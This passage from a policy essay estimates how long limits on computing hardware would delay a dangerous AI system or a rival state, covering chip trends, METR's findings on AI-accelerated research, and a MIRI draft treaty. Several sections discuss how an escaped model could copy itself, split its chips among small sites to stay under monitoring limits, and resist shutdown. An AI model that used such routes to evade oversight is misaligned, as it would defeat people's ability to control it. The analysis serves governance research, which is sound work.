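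An RTX 5090 running at 30% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The table shows roughly how many years it would be before one gaming card could train a dangerous model within 12 months, if cards at the same price improve by 49% a year. The columns show how many operations it would take to train the model today.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
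|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.9 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| 3× | 3.7 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 6× | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 60× | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The answers range from about one to 18 years, and nobody knows which column is right. The true dates are probably later for a single card, because training takes much more memory than running a model. Common training methods take about 16 bytes per parameter, so an RTX 5090 could train a model of only about two billion parameters. But denial would fail well before those dates against anyone who could get a few hundred cards. Barnett doubts that anyone would recognize the point of no return in advance, since nobody can measure how much uncontrolled hardware is too much.

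*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most exact figures, but for a rival country. It assumes that a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their best AI systems, while both keep adding chips and compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it cheats after two years, it needs only 5.7 months, because it has far more hardware. Gan calculates that monitoring is worth its cost only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the pause lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out a pause.

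Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the decimals don't indicate accuracy. There is also no pause to test the model on. But the model accounts for a problem that the shelf-life formula leaves out. Even if chips stopped getting cheaper and nobody published a better algorithm, the growing stock of chips alone would gradually weaken the agreement.

### How small could a dangerous computer be?

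Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium it is safe to keep in one place. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, points out that there is no equivalent calculation for computing. It describes a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe, and the ten biggest supercomputers as almost certainly big enough to run an extremely powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The range between the two is very wide.

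Estimates of how much computing power a capable model needs often start from the human brain. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. The H100, a chip released two years later, has a peak speed of almost exactly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reaching 10²¹ would take a million of them.

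In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming GPU of January 2023 could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that someone knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient.

Byrnes treated each signal passing through a synapse in the brain as roughly one operation, which gives at most about 10¹⁴ operations per second. He considered this a very conservative upper bound, and an RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. He also argued that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on such a card.

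A commenter objected that a graphics card reaches such speeds only on dense blocks of multiplications, while the brain's signals are sparse and irregular. If each signal required the card to fetch one byte from memory, an RTX 5090 could handle about 1.8 trillion signals per second, less than a fiftieth of the 10¹⁴. A more efficient program might avoid much of this memory access, but the estimate would then depend on a program nobody has written.

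Events since 2023 have not settled the question. Gaming cards now run models that match the previous year's frontier on many tests, but those models were trained in data centers, and Byrnes was writing about a different kind of system.

Estimates based on the human brain also give a low figure for training. A person who learns for 20 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second uses about 6 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Eight H100s could perform that many in a little over eight years. However, the figure leaves out what evolution contributed, and nobody knows how to copy the way a brain learns.

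Estimates based on language models have been much higher. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) discussed models of 10 to 100 trillion parameters and stressed how uncertain the necessary scale was. At 4 bits per parameter, such models would fill the memory of 63 to 625 H100s. The table applies the shelf-life formula to these cases, assuming that an H100 costs $26,000 and that purchases of up to $100,000 go unnoticed.

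| Hardware needed to run one dangerous system | Cost today | Shelf life if only chips improve | Shelf life if software also improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | about $2,500 | already over | already over |
| Eight H100s | $208,000 | 1.8 years | 4 months |
| 63 H100s | $1.6 million | 7.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 625 H100s | $16 million | 12.8 years | 2.3 years |

Even the largest of these machines costs less than the $26 million of hardware in the 260-fold example. If Byrnes is right, denial could only have stopped someone from developing such a system, not from running it.

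A particular harmful capability may also require much less than human-level intelligence. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes how shorter number formats, longer reasoning and software tools are bringing the abilities of large systems to compact models that run on consumer devices. According to Ansari, Puri found that models far below the legal thresholds can pose significant risks. Lowering the thresholds enough to catch these models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

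### When the opponent improves its own algorithms

The shelf-life formula takes algorithmic progress as given for both sides, but a model that can do AI research might change its rate. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason to stop before anyone has trained such a model, since more efficient algorithms could offset restrictions on hardware. It predicts that without a halt, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and says it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

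If algorithms start out improving sixfold a year and the pace of improvement doubles every year, the 260-fold fall in cost takes 1.5 years instead of 2.5. Acceleration shortens longer forecasts more, so the wait until one gaming card could train a 10²⁶-operation model falls from 4.6 years to 2.2.

In August 2025 forecasts were still mostly speculation, and experts disagreed a good deal. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Some economic models predicted that years of progress could then take months.

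METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

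The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR also found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

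The factor of two is quite uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Part of the speed-up may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures had begun to rise faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

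The next table converts METR's range into shelf lives for the 260-fold example. It assumes that algorithms had been improving sixfold a year and that the full acceleration applies to them. Doubling that pace would mean two sixfold gains a year, or 36-fold in total.

| Acceleration | Yearly gain from algorithms | Shelf life in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 2.5 |
| 1.1 times | 7× | 2.3 |
| 1.4 times | 12× | 1.9 |
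| 2 times | 36× | 1.4 |
| 2.9 times | 180× | 1.0 |

This conversion is crude because METR measured how fast one company's models improved, and an outsider doesn't automatically get that company's methods. Anthropic said it redacted information because it could accelerate other developers, so some of the methods are presumably still secret. An escaped Anthropic model could use those methods only if it had learned them or copied the research files along with its own weights.

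In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Research needs experiments

Anthropic's models work with Anthropic's hardware, while an escaped system would have very little. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Suppose an escaped system has 1,500 H100s and a leading company has 1.5 million, slightly fewer than Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 could have rented. The company then does research 32 times as fast. If the company's algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, the system's own research improves its algorithms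 by about 6% in the same year. With algorithms improving at that rate, the 260-fold example takes 12 years.

The square root is an assumption, though. With a fourth root, the system would gain over a third each year. Gundlach and colleagues and the 2025 study of 36 training innovations reach different conclusions about how much a lack of compute slows algorithmic progress.

Human work can also be a bottleneck. Readers discussing a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a case where researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the model. An AI system that could also choose experiments and interpret the results would escape this limit, but it would still have to wait for the experiments to finish.

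Denying a system computing power helps only if it still lacks the harmful capability when it escapes, because a system that can already do the damage doesn't need to do any research. Its lack of hardware also matters much less while companies and universities keep publishing results it can use. The case for denial is strongest during a worldwide pause, when the system would have to make every improvement itself. Barnett notes that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

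### Scattered computers are slow

An escaped system might have to rely on hacked gaming computers and small rented servers in many places. To train a model with 10 billion parameters, these machines have to exchange about 20 gigabytes each time they synchronize. That takes 27 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, compared with about a thirtieth of a second over an A100's fast links.

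Newer methods get around much of this by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. One such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Even with perfect connections, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 25,000 gaming cards for a year.

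Slow connections are a real obstacle to training a successor or running a model that needs 18 cards, but they hardly matter for a model that fits on one card, since each copy can work alone. If a model that small has the harmful capability, the outcome depends only on how long the work takes and whether anyone finds the machine first.

Finding every copy of an AI system could be very hard. Barnett refers to a threat model that METR published in 2024, in which AI systems acquire compute, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. He also describes a RAND report that covers remedies as extreme as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere. Even those might fail, because some data centers are shielded.

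### Defenders have better models

While the escaped system gathers what hardware it can, the companies with the biggest data centers keep building stronger models. Those models could look for intruders, fix software flaws and advise the police. The companies also have unreleased models that are better than anything the public can use. If the escaped system is older or smaller, the defenders start well ahead of it.

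The defenders have no lead over the escaped model at first if it was their own best model. They would pull ahead later if its stronger successors are trustworthy, but that is a lot to assume when the same company built the misaligned model that escaped. If development were paused, the defenders wouldn't pull ahead at all.

For a fixed harmful capability, the outcome depends on whether a better model can prevent the harm, which is more likely with software break-ins than with pathogens. If it can't, cheaper compute favors the attacker, no matter how far ahead the defenders' models are.

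### What a few years are worth

A control that fails after three years may still be worthwhile if people use the time. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the later danger at every level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. That figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research achieves. But a delay has some value under almost any assumption. This argument for controls is the only one that holds even when the opponent needs only a fixed level of capability and is certain to reach it eventually.

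Denial requires a plan that can be carried out within the delay it creates. Stockpiling vaccines or repairing important software might take two or three years. The chip features that Ansari describes would take at least five and a half years, so if denial held for 2.5 years, it would end before they were in wide use.

### How much each forecast depends on guesses

The forecasts depend to very different degrees on quantities nobody has measured. The most important is the minimum hardware a dangerous system needs. If an estimate of it is off by a factor of 1,000, the date when denial stops working shifts by 17 years if only chips improve, and by about three years if algorithms also improve sixfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of sixfold, denial lasts only 1.2 years longer in the 260-fold example.

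The table starts with the forecast that depends least on such guesses.

| Forecast | Estimate | Most important unmeasured inputs | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | compute gets harder to govern every year | none for the direction | chips and algorithms kept improving |
| Ansari, April 2026 | leverage over chipmakers ends between 2032 and 2036 | spread of chipmaking, progress in scattered training | too early to judge |
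| Gan, November 2026 | a pause holds for 18.9 months | value of a pause to each country, cost of monitoring | no pause to test it on |
| Barnett, August 2026 | controls fail once one consumer card can train a dangerous model | compute needed to train such a model | too early to judge |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ operations per second probably match the brain | how the brain computes, the right software | one chip reached that speed in 2022 |
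| Byrnes, January 2023 | 75% chance that one gaming card can run a human-level AGI | the same, plus how efficient the software can get | small models improved, but no AGI of the kind he described |

Gan assumes almost every number but doesn't need to estimate the minimum hardware for a capable model, because the models that a cheating country would have to match already exist when the pause begins. Barnett's condition would become a forecast if someone could measure how much training makes a model dangerous. Carlsmith and Byrnes do estimate the minimum hardware, and an error there would change every estimate of how long denial would hold against an escaped system.

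## Proposals for making denial last longer

Governments can influence most of the things that determine how long denial works, though not how much hardware a dangerous AI system needs. They can forbid smaller clusters of chips, slow down chipmakers or AI researchers, and track down the chips that people already own. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would do all of this. Judging by the arithmetic, combining the measures seems sensible, because most of them add little time on their own.

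### What each measure would buy

The table gives the shelf life, in years, for the earlier example, in which a capability needs $26 million of hardware and purchases of up to $100,000 go unnoticed. Chips improve by 49% a year unless the row states otherwise.

| Measure | No algorithmic progress | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
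| Threshold ten times stricter | 19.7 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Chips stop improving | no end | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Algorithms improve at half that pace | 13.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Both stop improving | no end | no end | no end |

Making the threshold ten times stricter adds ln 10 / ln(h × a) years. This is ln 10 / ln 1.49 = 5.8 years if only chips improve, and ln 10 / ln 8.94 = 1.05 years if algorithms also improve sixfold a year. The gain is the same whether a dangerous system needs a hundred chips or a million, because the formula doesn't include the cost of the capability. But regulators can only do this a few times, since three tenfold cuts would bring a $100,000 limit down to $100, which is less than most phones cost.

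If algorithms alone cut the cost sixfold a year, it would fall 260-fold in 3.1 years, so freezing chips at today's price-performance would make denial last only about seven months longer. A freeze would help much more against an escaped system that only has to run its existing weights and can't shrink itself any further, because the cost of running it would stop falling. However, people could still buy more of the existing chips, and those could get cheaper because Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make.

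Halving the pace of algorithmic progress adds 1.8 years at the sixfold rate, about three times as much as freezing chips. Stopping algorithmic progress completely adds more than 11 years.

### Lowering the threshold

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips has a threshold 47 times as high.

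The limit on cluster size makes the limit on training harder to break. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the forbidden level only through an unusually long training run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed an even lower limit, eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's website, they argue that a limit that is too low stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects, whereas one that is too high results in everyone dying. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the website, sets the limit at 16 and calls that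 probably still safe for some time. Choosing eight instead of 16 makes denial last 1.7 years longer if only chips improve, and about four months longer if algorithms also improve sixfold a year.

Neither limit would do much to stop someone from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for two copies of Amazon Ergo at 4 bits per parameter, as do four GB300s, which also stay just under the draft's limits. An escaped system with 1,500 H100s could divide them among 94 sites of 16 or fewer. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the sites first. MIRI's researchers designed the limits to prevent training and concede that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

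The limits would also have to fall as algorithms improve. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting capabilities would be better than limiting operations, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained. MIRI chose a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, well below the frontier, because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, in 2.6 years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one trained with 10²⁶ today. At threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years.

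The limit on clusters has the same problem. If each year a given capability takes a third as many operations as the year before, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large. The table shows how far the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall if research continued.

| Years after the agreement | Limit if algorithms improve threefold a year | Limit if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
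| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The limit would therefore reach ordinary PCs after 3.5 to 4.6 years at the threefold rate, or 2.2 to 2.8 years at the sixfold rate. It would reach them sooner if PCs also kept improving.

Inspectors could not keep up with such a schedule. Under the draft agreement, they are expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16 H100s, would take two years, and the draft has no date for single chips. At the threefold rate, the limit would have to be below two H100s by the time inspectors had registered the last clusters of 16. MIRI also concedes that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be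 monitored reliably.

The legal process, at least, wouldn't cause much delay. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, and an executive council would then have to approve the change. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a looser limit. Clusters that can do 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. This threshold is 63 times the MIRI limit, so the shelf life would be 1.9 years shorter if algorithms improve sixfold a year. But inspectors would have far fewer sites to find, and the sites would be larger.

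### Chipmaking tools and production caps

Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The draft agreement would have inspectors follow each chip from those plants to a monitored data center, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need the council's unanimous approval to buy chipmaking tools. A country that bought chips and then left the treaty would have an advantage for a few years, while one that left with its own factories could make chips for many years.

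Controls on chipmaking tools do little to slow the improvement of chips, because TSMC can still buy ASML's newest machines. They mainly stop other suppliers from emerging, so a few plants continue to make nearly all the chips and inspectors know where to look. To slow gains in price-performance, the draft would restrict research on chip manufacturing and on better AI chips. More efficient chips would also make a data center easier to hide, because it would use less electricity.

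The council could also cap annual production at roughly the number needed to replace worn-out chips. That number depends on how long chips last. With a stock of 20 million H100 equivalents, replacement would take 6.7 million a year if chips lasted three years, 4 million if they lasted five and 2 million if they lasted ten. If officials assumed five years and the chips lasted ten, the stock would keep growing. Even so, a cap of 4 million a year would be a drastic cut, since the world's stock grew by about 5 million between January and May 2026.

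David Krueger, an AI researcher, would go further. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most robust solution was to stop making the chips and shut down the factories, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A shutdown would be simpler to verify than a cap, since inspectors would only have to check that a plant was idle. But it would also stop production of chips for harmless uses and make existing chips more valuable to smugglers.

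### Limits on research

Halting hardware progress helps much more if algorithms also stop improving, so the draft agreement would restrict research on both. The software restrictions cover ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and ways to train it on scattered hardware. The earlier version was broader, covering any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only approved methods, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of illegal research.

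Officials would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organizations. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Watching a few hundred people would be fairly easy, but someone outside that group could still find a better algorithm.

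Such restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. A 1951 law lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. Biologists restricted some of their own experiments after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. None of these cases involved a field where so many people already knew the methods and could experiment on ordinary computers.

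A single algorithmic discovery could shorten the shelf life of denial by years. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for training 7.2-fold. If chips kept improving by 49% a year and algorithms otherwise stopped improving, one invention of that size would shorten the shelf life by five years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect even a complete ban to work forever, because people could still study existing language models and learn how to build better ones.

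Inspectors can interview a human researcher, but they may never find an AI system developing better algorithms on an unregistered server. This is a practical problem now, because METR has evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic.

### The chips that already exist

A ban on new chips would leave a very large stock of existing ones, around 20 million H100 equivalents by May 2026, according to Josh You (2026) in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The total is uncertain, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The estimates also include chips since retired and leave out gaming cards, which are the hardest to track.

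Estimates of how long a chip lasts vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI looked at five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, and found that developers kept using them to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader estimates that a chip is useful for 18 to 24 months of training and then about five more years of inference. Another expert in the article expects chips to break down after 5 to 10 years but to be economical for only 3 to 5.

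The physical lifetime is the one that matters for a production ban. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that owners with limited electricity replace working chips because newer ones earn more per kilowatt. Without newer chips, owners would probably keep the old ones until they failed. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, collected some evidence that this could take a long time. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old chips in full use, and Amazon's cloud division has claimed never to have retired an A100 server. He also found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. At that rate, half the chips would still work after 18 years. This evidence is anecdotal, and cloud companies benefit if investors think chips last a long time.

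The stock is also young. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so two thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was less than a year old. If production had stopped then and every chip lasted six years, those two thirds would keep working until at least the end of 2030. A production ban therefore takes many years to shrink the stock, unless governments also collect or destroy chips.

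Buying back 20 million chips would cost $520 billion at the H100's price of $26,000. At the average price of the same computing power in late 2025, it would cost about $226 billion, equal to Nvidia's revenue over two quarters. Princeton CITP argues that each new generation lowers the resale value of old chips, so a government that waited might pay less. But an H100 was no cheaper in July 2026 than a year earlier, and a ban on new chips would probably also keep prices high.

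Consolidation would cost less because most owners could keep their chips. Under the draft, large data centers would stay where they are and accept inspectors, while smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings and their owners would use them remotely. Governments could offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated and buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them. Ownership has also become more concentrated, with the five largest cloud companies' share of AI compute rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of it.

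The problem with registration is the chips that governments would miss. If they found 99% of 20 million H100 equivalents, they would miss 200,000. Even at 99.9%, they would miss 20,000, which is enough for 13 escaped systems with 1,500 each. The draft agreement estimates that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Registration would work much better against a rival state, which needs more chips than it could easily hide.

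### How invasive the limits would be

Some supporters argue that halting progress in chips would be no more invasive than nuclear controls, which they say also discouraged research and made nuclear technology more expensive without spying on ordinary people. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, dangerous AI would stay off home computers for a very long time, so nobody would need to monitor those computers. As a further safeguard, AI chips that cost more than $1,000 could be restricted to software with an approved digital signature, as phones and game consoles already are.

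The nuclear record supports only part of this argument. Uranium enrichment became far cheaper while the controls were in place. Physicists have studied laser enrichment since the 1970s, and governments have generally not restricted the basic research. No very cheap method has emerged, but this may be due more to physics than to regulation. Safety rules and construction problems have probably also raised the cost of nuclear power more than controls on bomb material have.

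Signed software would also be a bigger change than the comparison with phones suggests, because anyone who dislikes a phone's restrictions can buy an ordinary computer. A law requiring it on fast chips would affect scientists, film studios and many gamers. The hardware might be fairly simple. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small circuits that each check for a valid license and together take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype of such controls.

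Opponents argue that the limits would eventually reach ordinary computers, and that enforcing them would require surveillance few states would accept. MIRI's researchers think monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, which is one reason they want to restrict research instead. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

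Much of this dispute depends on how well a research ban would work. If chips stopped improving and a ban reduced algorithmic progress to a tenth of its sixfold pace, or about 20% a year, the limit of 16 H100s would reach ordinary PCs after 22 to 28 years instead of 2.2 to 2.8. The supporters would then be right that there was plenty of time, but one secret invention as important as the transformer would shorten that time by 11 years. If the ban only halved the pace, the limit would reach ordinary PCs in four to six years.

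### Time for defenses

Heim and Pilz have a more modest aim. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, so they want governments to prepare for that. In some cases, governments could limit access to compute to lengthen the warning period, especially when a capability is hard to defend against.

MIRI's researchers don't think defenses will be enough. They consider it very likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage until defenders have repaired all the important systems. The researchers therefore want a halt that could last for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough.

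Denial could last for decades only if progress slowed drastically. For the shelf life in the 260-fold example to reach 30 years, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency together could improve by only 20% a year (260^(1/30) ≈ 1.2). Chip price-performance alone now improves by 49% a year. Adding a few years would be much easier. A tenfold stricter threshold and algorithmic progress at half its usual pace would together extend the shelf life from 2.5 to 6.1 years.

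Unless governments can bring about that standstill, the extra time is better spent on defenses that will still work when the hardware is common. Where defense is especially hard, as with engineered pathogens, a longer delay would justify greater sacrifices.
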